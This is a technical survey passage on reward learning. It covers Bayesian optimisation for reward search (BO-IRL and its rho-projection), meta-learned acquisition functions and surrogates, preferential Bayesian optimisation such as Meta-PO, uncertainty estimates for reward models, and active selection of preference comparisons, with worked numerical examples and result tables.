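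Language models can provide a dense reward without source tasks. The Eureka system has GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trains a policy on each and uses the results to revise the code. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. *R²E* (2026) has the same two levels as meta-learned rewards. On its robot-hand tasks, it uses the success rate to select among candidate rewards but never to train the policies.

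This approach uses its external reward on the target task instead, because measuring each candidate's success rate requires a full training run there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that these systems still have to choose which candidates to test with a training run.

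## Bayesian optimisation when each evaluation is expensive

If scoring one candidate reward takes a full training run, a search can afford perhaps a few dozen candidates. Differentiating through a whole run is usually impractical, but Bayesian optimisation needs only the score of each candidate it tries. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs, and adds that it tolerates noisy measurements. The procedure is a loop:

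1. Score a few candidates, picked at random or spread evenly over the allowed range.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Rate untested candidates with the acquisition rule and pick the one with the highest rating.
4. Score that candidate and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

### The surrogate and the acquisition rule

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of any set of candidates as jointly Gaussian, with a kernel that sets how strongly the scores of two candidates correlate. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

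$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the list of a candidate's parameters, and the length scale ℓ sets how far away one measurement still affects the predictions. Write *y* for the scores so far, *K* for the matrix of kernel values between the tested candidates, **k**(*x*) for the kernel values between those candidates and a new one, and σ² for the noise variance. With a prior mean of zero, the new candidate's predicted score has mean and variance

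$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the known scores. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on which candidates have been tested, not on how they scored.

The most common acquisition rule is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a new score would beat the best one so far, counting a worse score as zero:

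$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = s\left[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - y_{\text{best}}}{s(x)}$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and φ is its density.

Suppose higher scores are better, the prior variance and length scale are both 1, and the only test so far gave a score of 0.5 without noise. At distance 1 from that candidate, the kernel is e^(−1/2) = 0.61. The predicted score is therefore 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the standard deviation is √(1 − e^(−1)) = 0.80. Other distances give:

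| Distance from the tested candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A candidate at distance 0.1 has a 49% chance of beating the first score of 0.5, but only by a little. At distance 3 the chance falls to 31%, but the gain could be large. Expected improvement is highest at a distance of about 1.3, where the first result still raises the predicted score and the uncertainty is still large. If the first score had been −0.5, the expected improvement would be 0.43 at distance 1 and 0.69 at distance 3, so the search would move much further away.

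### Searching for rewards that explain demonstrations

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies this loop to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its method, BO-IRL, scores a candidate reward by computing the best policy for it and then the negative log-likelihood of the expert's demonstrations under that policy, where lower is better. MandRIL also must solve for a policy at every update, but it needs a gradient as well. BO-IRL uses only the score, so the reward function can contain sudden jumps.

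*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) had already applied Bayesian optimisation to inverse reinforcement learning when Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote that nobody had. It fitted a Gaussian process to a likelihood that took a lot of computation to evaluate, and used Bayesian optimisation to concentrate the evaluations where the likelihood was high.

The obvious version, with an RBF kernel on the reward parameters, worked poorly. In one of the test worlds, an agent collects coins on a 6 × 6 grid, and the reward for a square with *c* coins is

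$$R = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\theta_1(c - \theta_0)}} + \theta_2$$

Changing θ₂ adds a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Two candidates that differ only in having θ₂ = −2 and θ₂ = 2 must therefore get the same score. But they are 4 units apart, and with a length scale of 1 their kernel value is e^(−8), or about 0.0003. The two scores are therefore almost uncorrelated under the surrogate, so the search may solve for a second policy even though the score will be the same.

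### The ρ-projection

BO-IRL avoids this by comparing what the rewards imply about behaviour instead of comparing their parameters. For a demonstration τ, it generates *M* random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length, and computes

$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

If the demonstration has a return of 3 and two random trajectories have returns of 1 and 0, ρ is 0.84. A constant bonus raises all three returns equally and leaves ρ at 0.84. With several demonstrations, each candidate reward is represented by a list of ρ values, and a standard RBF kernel compares these lists. The normalising sum *Z* cancels, so computing ρ requires only adding up rewards along fixed trajectories. The acquisition rule can therefore rate many candidates without training any policies.

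Potential-based shaping also cancels, but only approximately, because the trajectories share a first state but may end in different ones. After *L* steps, γ^*L* times the last state's potential remains. With γ = 0.9, that is 21% of the potential after 15 steps and 0.5% after 50. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as trajectories get longer, or at any length if all trajectories end in the same state.

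They also argue that ρ maps every other kind of policy-invariant reward to a single point, but this holds only for rewards that give the trajectories the same probabilities. Tripling the reward in the example leaves the best policy unchanged but raises ρ from 0.84 to above 0.99. This doesn't harm BO-IRL, because tripling the reward also changes the likelihood that the surrogate predicts.

The choice of random trajectories can matter more. If they all score far below the demonstration, ρ is close to 1 for many different rewards, and the kernel cannot distinguish those rewards. Balakrishnan and colleagues used five random trajectories per demonstration on the coin grid and 2,000 on a road network with 20,199 states.

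### What the experiments found

The experiments measured how often each method found a reward whose policy matched the expert's return, and how many iterations this took. The road network is that of Börlange in Sweden, with artificial trips generated from a known reward. In the maze, the agent steers a ball to a hidden target. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of iterations in brackets:

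| Method | Coin grid | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with ρ-projection | 70% (16.0) | 100% (2.0) | 80% (51.4) |
| BO-IRL with RBF kernel | 50% (30.0) | 80% (9.5) | 20% (28.0) |
| BO-IRL with Matérn kernel | 60% (22.2) | 100% (5.6) | 20% (56.0) |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 80% (630.5) | 80% (98.0) | not run |
| AIRL | 70% (70.4) | 100% (80.0) | 80% (90.0) |
| Guided cost learning | 40% (277.5) | 80% (375.0) | 0% |

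The Matérn kernel is similar to the RBF kernel but is meant for less smooth functions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes a random walk through possible rewards and solves for a policy at each step. On the coin grid, it succeeded slightly more often than BO-IRL but needed about 39 times as many iterations. AIRL and guided cost learning train a policy alongside the reward, so each of their iterations takes less computation, and the iteration counts do not show which method used less computation overall.

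The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per setting, so a lead of 70% over 50% would be a difference of two runs. The maze provides the strongest evidence for the ρ-projection, at 80% against 20%, although the paper's appendix contradicts this table by describing the Matérn kernel as better there. Policy invariance probably doesn't explain this gain, because the maze reward's only two parameters are the target's coordinates, and neither adds a constant to the reward. The projection may have helped because it also places rewards near each other when they explain the demonstrations about equally well. On 54 real trips through Börlange, the ρ-projection fitted the data slightly worse than the ordinary kernels.

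BO-IRL also returns the fitted surrogate, which maps how well different rewards explain the demonstrations. On the coin grid and the road network, this map had several separate regions of good rewards, while the Bayesian method found mainly the region around the true reward. BO-IRL found some rewards that explained the demonstrations better than the expert's true reward did.

### When a better fit gives a worse reward

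In a fourth test, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target. The reward had two parameters, a distance threshold and a penalty for exceeding it. After 11 iterations, BO-IRL had found a small threshold, which requires the gripper to get close to the target. By iteration 90 it had found a large threshold that explained the demonstrations better, but policies trained on it succeeded less often. The fault lay in the search's objective, because a better fit to the demonstrations did not produce a better policy.

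Even setting two numbers took 270 training runs in this test. Policy training is random, so Balakrishnan and colleagues trained three policies for each of the 90 candidates and averaged the results.

If the target task has a success check, Bayesian optimisation can optimise measured success instead. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) divides a reward into components, such as distance and speed, and uses Bayesian optimisation to set their weights. Testing each set of weights requires training a policy. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the same approach for language models, where a reward model usually gives one score to a whole response. The search sets the weights of a formula that divides this score among the response's tokens.

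In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an AI agent writes candidate rewards as code and reads a log of earlier attempts before writing more. Each candidate again uses one training run from a fixed budget. Code can express rewards that no short list of weights covers, but this method lacks the Gaussian process's explicit estimate of uncertainty.

### Learning the acquisition rule from source tasks

All these searches start from scratch on each target task, and expected improvement uses the same formula for every problem. If the target resembles earlier tasks, a rule trained on those tasks could choose better points to evaluate.

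Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*, train such a rule with reinforcement learning. Their method, MetaBO, keeps the Gaussian process and replaces the formula for expected improvement with a small neural network. For each candidate, the network takes the predicted score, the standard deviation, the candidate's parameters, the number of steps taken and the total budget. Meta-training works as follows:

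1. Draw a source function and start an optimisation run on it.
2. Let the network rate a set of candidates, and pick one at random, with higher-rated candidates more likely.
3. Evaluate the candidate, update the Gaussian process, and penalise the network by the regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the best one found so far.
4. After a batch of complete runs, update the network to reduce the total penalty.

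Step 3 requires the best possible score on each source function, or an approximation of it from a coarse grid. Because the penalty covers the whole run, an evaluation that doesn't improve the score can still lower the total penalty by improving later choices. Volpp and colleagues observed this in MetaBO, which used its first evaluations to identify which version of the function it was optimising and then moved quickly to the best region.

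The most realistic test was balancing an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, using a controller with four adjustable parameters. MetaBO trained in a simulator that left out friction and varied the pendulum's lengths and masses by up to 25%. On the real machine, it consistently found a working controller in fewer than ten trials. Expected improvement did not reliably find one within 25 trials, and neither did the transfer acquisition function, an earlier method that combines expected improvement with predictions from a separate Gaussian process for each source task.

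MetaBO also did better than both when tuning the settings of two machine-learning algorithms, with 35 source datasets and 15 new ones. On random functions that shared only a general level of smoothness, it matched or slightly beat expected improvement. Transfer was easy on its standard benchmarks because the source and target functions were copies of one formula, with inputs shifted by at most 0.1 and outputs rescaled by at most 10%.

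### Adapting the rule to a new kind of problem

MetaBO's network stays fixed on the target task. Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu (2021), in *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, adapt the network with a method based on MAML. They first combined MAML with a standard reinforcement-learning network that estimates the long-term value of each possible evaluation. This combination beat expected improvement on the training functions, but its regret on new functions was much higher because it had overfitted to the kinds of function it trained on.

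Their method, FSAF, makes three changes:

- It trains five copies of the network together, with a term that pushes them apart, so that they represent a range of plausible rules.
- It includes some examples of choices made by expected improvement, which act as a prior.
- Its outer loop moves the starting point so that five adaptation steps end close to where a sixth would lead.

The first change reduced overfitting the most. One copy and five copies performed almost equally well in training, but five did much better on new functions. The examples from expected improvement made training faster and steadier. The method barely learned without the new outer-loop objective.

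FSAF was best or close to best on five benchmark functions and on five real datasets, which included air quality and electricity-grid stability. These comparisons use the median run, and the rest of the distribution is less favourable to FSAF. On one family of periodic functions that FSAF had not seen in training, the median regret after 50 evaluations was 0.009, against 0.012 for expected improvement. But in the worst quarter of runs, regret was at least 0.39 for FSAF and at least 0.06 for expected improvement. Someone with a single target task and no money for a second attempt might reasonably prefer expected improvement, which is also simpler.

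FSAF also uses "few-shot" in an unusual sense, where one shot is a whole function to practise on rather than a single comparison or demonstration, as in the earlier sections. When the task was to tune a learning algorithm, one shot was an extra dataset with results for 1,000 settings. If FSAF were applied to rewards, one-shot adaptation would require a related task on which someone had already tested many candidate rewards.

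### Learning the surrogate from source tasks

Source tasks can also be used to train the surrogate. A deep kernel passes each candidate through a neural network before measuring distances, so candidates that behave alike can end up close together. It learns this transformation from data, whereas the ρ-projection uses a formula derived from theory. *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) trains the network by running complete searches on source tasks and updating it to reduce the remaining gap to the best score. The acquisition rule stays fixed, so the kernel is trained to work well with that rule.

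A neural process is a network that replaces the Gaussian process. It takes all the tested candidates and their scores as input and predicts a distribution over a new candidate's score. It works like GPO, but with candidates instead of survey questions.

Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, train one transformer both to predict scores and to rate candidates. A candidate's rating does not depend on the order of earlier tests or on which other candidates are being considered. Reinforcement learning alone trained this network badly, because a search gives useful feedback only when it finds a new best score. In a random search, the *t*-th test is a new best with probability 1/*t*, so 100 tests produce only about five new bests. Maraval and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict held-out scores from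 the source tasks, which provides feedback on every data point.

The neural acquisition process, a neural network, had lower regret than MetaBO and a deep-kernel method on four kinds of problem: tuning learning algorithms, tuning the 135 settings of an optimisation program, designing antibody sequences and designing circuits. In tuning learning algorithms, its performance after 100 steps matched that of a transformer about 17 times its size. Each search space needs its own trained model, so someone who added a parameter to a reward function would have to train a new one.

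Except for Meta-PO, which adapts to people's preferences and belongs with methods for choosing comparisons, all these methods were tested on standard optimisation problems instead of rewards learned from people. One likely reason is the cost of source data. In the algorithm-tuning test, Maraval and colleagues trained on about 80,000 evaluations per search space, most of which came from existing tables of results. If each evaluation were a policy-training run at the $25 that Christiano and colleagues paid in 2017, the source data would cost $2 million. Meta-learned search makes more sense when a cheap simulator can stand in for the real task, as with the pendulum.

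### How many reward parameters the search can handle

BO-IRL learned two or three parameters in each test, with budgets of 50 evaluations on the road network and 100 on the coin grid. Adding parameters makes each evaluation less informative, because candidates are further apart. If every parameter lies between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random candidates averages *d*/6 for *d* parameters. With a length scale of 1, the kernel value at that distance is 0.78 for three parameters, 0.19 for 20 and 0.0002 for 100. With 100 parameters, evaluating one candidate therefore gives almost no information about a typical other candidate.

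For years, researchers considered about 20 parameters the practical limit for Bayesian optimisation. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) note that simple versions can do worse than random search above ten parameters. Recent methods handle far more by making the length scale grow with √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, to cancel the growth in distance between points. With this change, ordinary Gaussian processes with expected improvement do well on problems with more than 6,000 parameters. Doumont and colleagues found that even a linear surrogate could match them on problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters. With a plain linear model, the search keeps picking candidates at the edge of the allowed range, so they first map the candidates onto a sphere.

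A linear model cannot describe a complicated function over its whole range, so these searches are probably not finding the best candidate overall. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) concludes that at around 1,000 parameters, good results come from local search rather than an accurate surrogate. Successful methods generate many of their candidates by changing about 20 parameters of the best ones found so far. A good starting reward from the source tasks would therefore matter more when searching for a reward function, because the search may never go far from it.

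Small budgets also limit what the surrogate can learn about the parameters. Many Gaussian processes fit a separate length scale for each parameter, so that important parameters count for more. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) shows why this can fail. The data affect these length scales only through the distances between tested candidates, and *n* candidates have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances. Ten candidates have 45, so with more than 45 parameters, some changes to the length scales have no effect on how well the surrogate fits the data but can still alter its predictions for new candidates.

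Tang and colleagues therefore used one shared length scale. On 100-parameter test functions, this found better solutions than separate length scales, even when the parameters differed in importance. Separate length scales did better only when the differences were extreme. On six realistic problems with 100 to 6,392 parameters, the shared length scale did clearly better on two robot-control tasks, but the results on the other four were weaker or mixed.

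These advances help less with rewards than the parameter counts suggest, because nearly all the tests allowed about 1,000 evaluations, while BO-IRL had between a twentieth and a tenth of that number. In the robot-control benchmarks, the parameters also belonged to the controller, so each evaluation meant running the robot rather than training a policy. The BO-IRL paper lists larger reward spaces as future work.

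Bayesian optimisation suits rewards with only a few adjustable numbers, such as the weights on a handful of components. It cannot practically tune a full reward network. Hejna and Sadigh's has more than 130,000 weights, and comparisons already provide a gradient for training it. The shared reward functions that LoRe and MRM learn from source users could serve as the components, leaving about two to ten weights to search. Bayesian optimisation would be pointless for fitting these weights to comparisons, which is already a convex problem, but it could be useful when the only feedback is how well a policy performs after training.

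## Choosing which comparisons to ask a person

The searches in the previous section need a number for every candidate they test, and people are poor at supplying such numbers. Li, Liao and Holz (2025) point out in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* that people use rating scales differently and that what they have just seen biases their next rating. Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps the same loop but asks for choices instead of ratings. The system shows two or more options, the person picks a favourite, and the system updates the surrogate with that choice to decide what to show next.

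### Fitting a hidden utility to choices

The surrogate is still a Gaussian process, but it now models a utility *g*(*x*), the person's hidden score for option *x*. If the person picks option *c* from a set, the model gives that choice the probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{g(c)}}{\sum_j e^{g(j)}}$$

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The exact formulas for a Gaussian process's mean and variance require measured scores, which choices don't provide, so the program uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable utilities given the choices so far, then fits a Gaussian centred on them, with its width set by the curvature of the log probability at that point.

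Suppose options A and B are so far apart that their utilities are uncorrelated, each with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the person picks A, the most probable utilities become 0.34 for A and −0.34 for B. The standard deviation of the difference falls only from 1.41 to 1.18, whereas two exact scores would have reduced it to 0. The choice also changes the predicted utilities of options the person has not seen. With a length scale of 1, an option at distance 1 from A now has a predicted utility of 0.61 × 0.34 = 0.2.

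A question is useful only if the model is uncertain about the difference in reward between the options. Before any answers, the variance of that difference is 2(1 − *k*), where *k* is the kernel value between the two options. The standard deviation is 0.89 for options at distance 1 and 0.10 for options at distance 0.1. Two nearly identical options therefore make a poor question, even when the model is very uncertain about each one's reward.

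### Finding the best option or learning the whole reward

Someone editing a photo needs only one good setting, but a reward model for training a policy also has to rank mediocre and bad responses, because the policy produces many of them while it learns. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order.

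These aims need different questions. If three responses have rewards of 3, 0.1 and 0, a person will pick the first over either of the others about 95% of the time, so a handful of answers is enough to find the best one. But they will pick the second over the third only 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 1,100 independent answers to order that pair correctly with 95% confidence. A search for the best response can skip this comparison, but a method that must order every pair will use almost all its questions on it.

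### How much a choice reveals compared with a score

The Bradley–Terry model describes a person who privately scores each option, with random errors from a particular distribution, and picks the higher score. Seeing only the choice loses some of the information in the scores, and more is lost as the utility gap between the options grows. The noisy difference between the two scores carries Fisher information of 1/3 about that gap, while the choice alone carries *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of picking the first option. For a near-tie this is about 1/4, so the choice keeps about three-quarters of the information. It keeps 14% when the gap is 3 and 2% when the gap is 5.

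Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use this property of near-ties to prove that comparisons can be almost as good as scores for finding the best option. In each round, their algorithm repeatedly asks about the pair whose difference is most uncertain, then discards every option that is almost certainly worse than another. The remaining options are increasingly close in utility, so later answers are more informative.

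They measure performance by regret, which here adds up, over all *T* comparisons, how far the options shown fell short of the best one. It grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Γ(*T*) is the most that *T* observations could reveal under the chosen kernel. Suppose the algorithm has to return an option that the true best beats with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. With an RBF kernel, the number of comparisons then grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν and *d* parameters, it grows as 1/ε^(2 + *d*/ν). Both are the rates known for numeric scores.

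The result assumes that the kernel is known, that the utility is not too irregular for that kernel, and that every answer is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry model. The last assumption is doubtful when the algorithm asks the same person a question again, because they may remember their earlier answer. Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that the match with numeric scores is informal, because the known limit for scores assumes Gaussian noise and Bradley–Terry implies a different kind of noise.

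Bounds of "the same order" can also differ by a large constant factor. An earlier bound contained the factor κ², where κ is the largest value of 1/(*P*(1 − *P*)) over all pairs. This value is 4 if every pair is a tie, but 22,028 if utilities range from −5 to 5. Kayal and colleagues remove κ from the growth rate, since after the first round no remaining option beats another more than 75% of the time. But κ still affects the first round and the number of comparisons needed for the theorem to apply. Even if no option beats another more than 95% of the time, the published condition requires more than a billion comparisons.

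This is a limit of the proof, and the algorithm may do well much sooner. In simulations, it had lower regret than MaxMinLCB, an earlier algorithm with a guarantee, on several test functions and on recommending restaurants from Yelp ratings. The experiments did not compare it with a method that received numeric scores.

### Learning from earlier users with Meta-PO

Preferential Bayesian optimisation normally begins each session with random options. Tuning a photo this way takes 10 to 15 rounds, which Li and colleagues consider too many for everyday use. Their method, Meta-PO, shortens the search by using the choices of earlier users.

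The photo task has 12 adjustable parameters, such as brightness, contrast and the colour of the shadows. In each round, the user picks a favourite from 25 versions of the photo, all taken from a flat two-dimensional slice through the 12-dimensional space. Meta-PO builds the slice in four steps:

1. Put the user's favourite so far at the centre.
2. Choose one corner by maximising a transfer acquisition function, with earlier users' sessions as the source tasks.
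3. Simulate how the user might respond to that corner, update the surrogate accordingly, and choose the next corner for the further improvement it should bring.
4. Reflect both corners through the centre to get the other two.

Meta-PO stores a separate Gaussian process for each earlier session. In round *k*, the transfer acquisition function rates an option *x* as

$$a_k(x) = (1-d_k)\,\mathrm{EI}_{\text{new}}(x) + d_k \sum_i w_i\, I_i(x)$$

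EI_new is the expected improvement under the new user's own surrogate, and *I*ᵢ is the improvement that earlier model *i* predicts. The program sets the weight *w*ᵢ by checking how often model *i* and the new user's model rank options in the same order, across all the pairs that the new user has compared. Earlier models that match more often get more weight. In simulations, these weights led to 51% lower final regret than weights based on each earlier model's confidence.

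The factor *d*ₖ gradually reduces the influence of earlier users. It stays at 1 for the first three rounds, so the new user's choices initially affect this formula only through the similarity weights, although their favourite already sets the centre of each slice. It then falls to 0, but the rate is unclear because the published slope of 8 per round would end all influence from earlier users at round four. Li and colleagues may have meant a fade over eight rounds, ending at round 11.

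The Meta-PO study had 36 participants in three groups of 12. The first group worked without transfer on four themes: warm, cold, golden hour and blue hour. Their sessions produced the earlier models that Meta-PO used for the other two groups. One of those groups worked on the same themes, and the other worked on winter, summer, pastel and vintage. Everyone edited 16 photos, with 15 rounds per photo, and marked when they were first satisfied.

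| Group | Photos with a satisfactory result | Average rounds to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 76.6% | 9.54 |
| Transfer, same themes | 97.4% | 5.86 |
| Transfer, new themes | 95.8% | 7.41 |

The averages leave out photos that never satisfied the user, which makes the group without transfer look better than it was. If each of those photos counted as 16 rounds, the averages would be about 11.1, 6.1 and 7.8. The group without transfer also used the simulated look-ahead in step 3, so the difference between the first two groups is good evidence that earlier users' choices help.

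The evidence for transfer to new themes is weaker. Nobody worked on winter, summer, pastel or vintage without transfer, so those themes may have been easier. Winter and summer also resemble the earlier themes cold and warm. Li and colleagues did not test a theme unlike all the earlier ones or vary the number of earlier users.

In a smaller study, ten people adjusted seven parameters controlling the position, colour and brightness of a light in a virtual living room. Four people worked without transfer and took 6.85 rounds on average. The other six worked with transfer from the first four people's sessions and averaged 4.05 rounds on the same themes and 5.33 on new ones. Li and colleagues ran no significance tests because there were so few participants.

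Meta-PO could in principle tune the weights of a reward function in the same way. But rendering 25 photos takes almost no computation, while comparing 25 candidate rewards would require training a policy for each, or 150 training runs over six rounds. A version for rewards would have to show far fewer options per round, so each choice would reveal less about the person's preferences.

### Uncertainty estimates for large reward models

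Gaussian processes become slow as answers accumulate, because the standard computation grows with the cube of the number of answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reports that preferential Bayesian optimisation got through only about 850 comparisons in ten hours on a test function with two parameters. With ten parameters, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons.

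For language models, they keep the usual neural reward model and apply the Laplace approximation to its last layer only. If that layer computes a weighted sum of features, the uncertainty about a comparison with feature difference Δ is

$$u(\Delta) = \sqrt{\Delta^{\top} H^{-1} \Delta}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_j P_j(1-P_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons so far and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose λ is 1 and a chatbot user has judged ten pairs that differed by one point in thoroughness and not at all in plainness, all of them near-ties. The uncertainty about another such pair is then 0.53. For a pair that differs by one point in plainness it is still 1, so the next question should be about plain language.

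*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others. The first trains several small networks on top of a frozen language model and measures how much they disagree. The second does the same with several sets of small weight adjustments throughout the language model. The third measures how much the implicit reward of a fine-tuned policy changes when random parts of the network are switched off.

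Disagreement between networks can be misleading, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. If one network gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0 and another gives them 11 and 10, the networks agree completely about the comparison, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the networks is 7.1. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

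The main score rewards confidence when a model is right and penalises it when the model is wrong. The last-layer Laplace method led in most settings but did worse than the small networks on UltraFeedback training data. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to predict preferences on about 26 million comparisons. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than the methods that adjust it.

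Features learned from source comparisons give better uncertainty estimates as well as better predictions. This matters when labels are few, because most earlier studies of reward uncertainty started from general-purpose models. The gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether better scores lead to better choices of comparisons to ask a person.

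### When choosing pairs beats picking them at random

Cercola and colleagues tested that step on a small language model with 70 million parameters. Their rule draws one plausible reward function from the estimated distribution and selects the response it ranks highest. It then selects a second response, using a mixing parameter to set the balance between choosing a strong response and choosing one that is hard to compare with the first. A larger reward model labelled the comparisons in place of a person.

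After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new choices, against 56.1% with random pairs. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. All five settings beat random pairs in both tests. The random baseline got slightly worse with more than twice the data, so its scores evidently vary by a percentage point or more. An even mix did best at 1,400 comparisons and using only strong rivals did best at 3,500, so the results don't show which setting to choose for a different number of comparisons.

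*ActiveUltraFeedback* is a much larger test. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts and used different rules to pick two of the answers for labelling. The labels came from another language model, which scored each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The experimenters then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset, and separately fine-tuned a language model on it. The figures are percentage points gained over the starting model:

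| How the rule picks two answers | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely winner and its closest challenger (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
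| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small model from one family, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for fine-tuning and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain comparison did not improve the reward model. With both rules designed to find the best answer, the reward model scored about five points lower than with random pairs. These rules did find good answers, but comparing two good answers gave the reward model little information about bad ones. MaxMinLCB has a mathematical guarantee for finding the best option, but this does not help when the aim is to train a reward model.

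The two rules that selected for large gaps beat random pairs on both measures. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Active selection helped reward models less, and they needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. With two other fine-tuning algorithms, random pairs did much better than in the table, but only with large datasets.

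These savings apply only to labels, and the system still has to generate 30 answers per prompt, which takes more computing than usual. It also uses thousands of labels from a model judge, far more than the few dozen that one new user might supply.

### Large gaps or near-ties

Zhao and Jun reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Their aim is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed list. For each pair, they compute a confidence interval for the difference in reward. If the whole interval lies above or below zero, the winner is already clear and more labels would be wasted, however wide the interval is. Their practical rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

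$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^{\top} z|$$

where *z* is the difference in features, θ̂ᵀ*z* is the estimated difference in reward, and *D*(*z*) is half the width of its interval.

They illustrate the saving with *d* pairs, each testing a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals keeps selecting every pair and needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels. Their rule soon stops selecting the easy pairs and needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 110 labels instead of 1,000.

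Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm whose label count depends on how difficult the problem is. When the reward differences are bounded, the main term of that count is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, but it excludes the labels used in an initial warm-up phase. With ten features, 100 pairs and no choice more one-sided than 90% to 10%, the published formula requires more than six million warm-up labels for 95% confidence. The simpler rule has no warm-up. Zhao and Jun report that both methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

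The disagreement with *ActiveUltraFeedback* is smaller than it looks, because the information a comparison gives about the reward weights, *P*(1 − *P*)ΔΔᵀ, depends on both how much the responses differ and how close the choice is. With a single weight of 1, responses that differ by 0.5 are nearly tied and give 0.06 units of information. A difference of 2.4 gives the maximum, 0.44, even though the person picks the winner 92% of the time. At a difference of 6, the answer is almost certain and the information falls to 0.09.

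A learner that doesn't yet know what a person values should ask about responses that differ clearly. Near-ties are worth asking about when they involve a real trade-off, such as a thorough answer against a plain one, or when the learner has already resolved the easier pairs. A near-tie between two almost identical responses gives little information, as Hejna and Sadigh's labeller found when the clips of the robot looked the same.

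### Combining a few human labels with a biased judge

Comparisons from model judges are cheap, but a reward model trained only on them learns the judge's preferences. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine many judge labels with a few human ones in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They assume that a human chooses according to the reward difference *X*ᵀθ, while the judge chooses according to *X*ᵀθ + *W*ᵀ*a*. The extra term is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers. *W* describes the features that trigger the bias, and *a* is its unknown strength.

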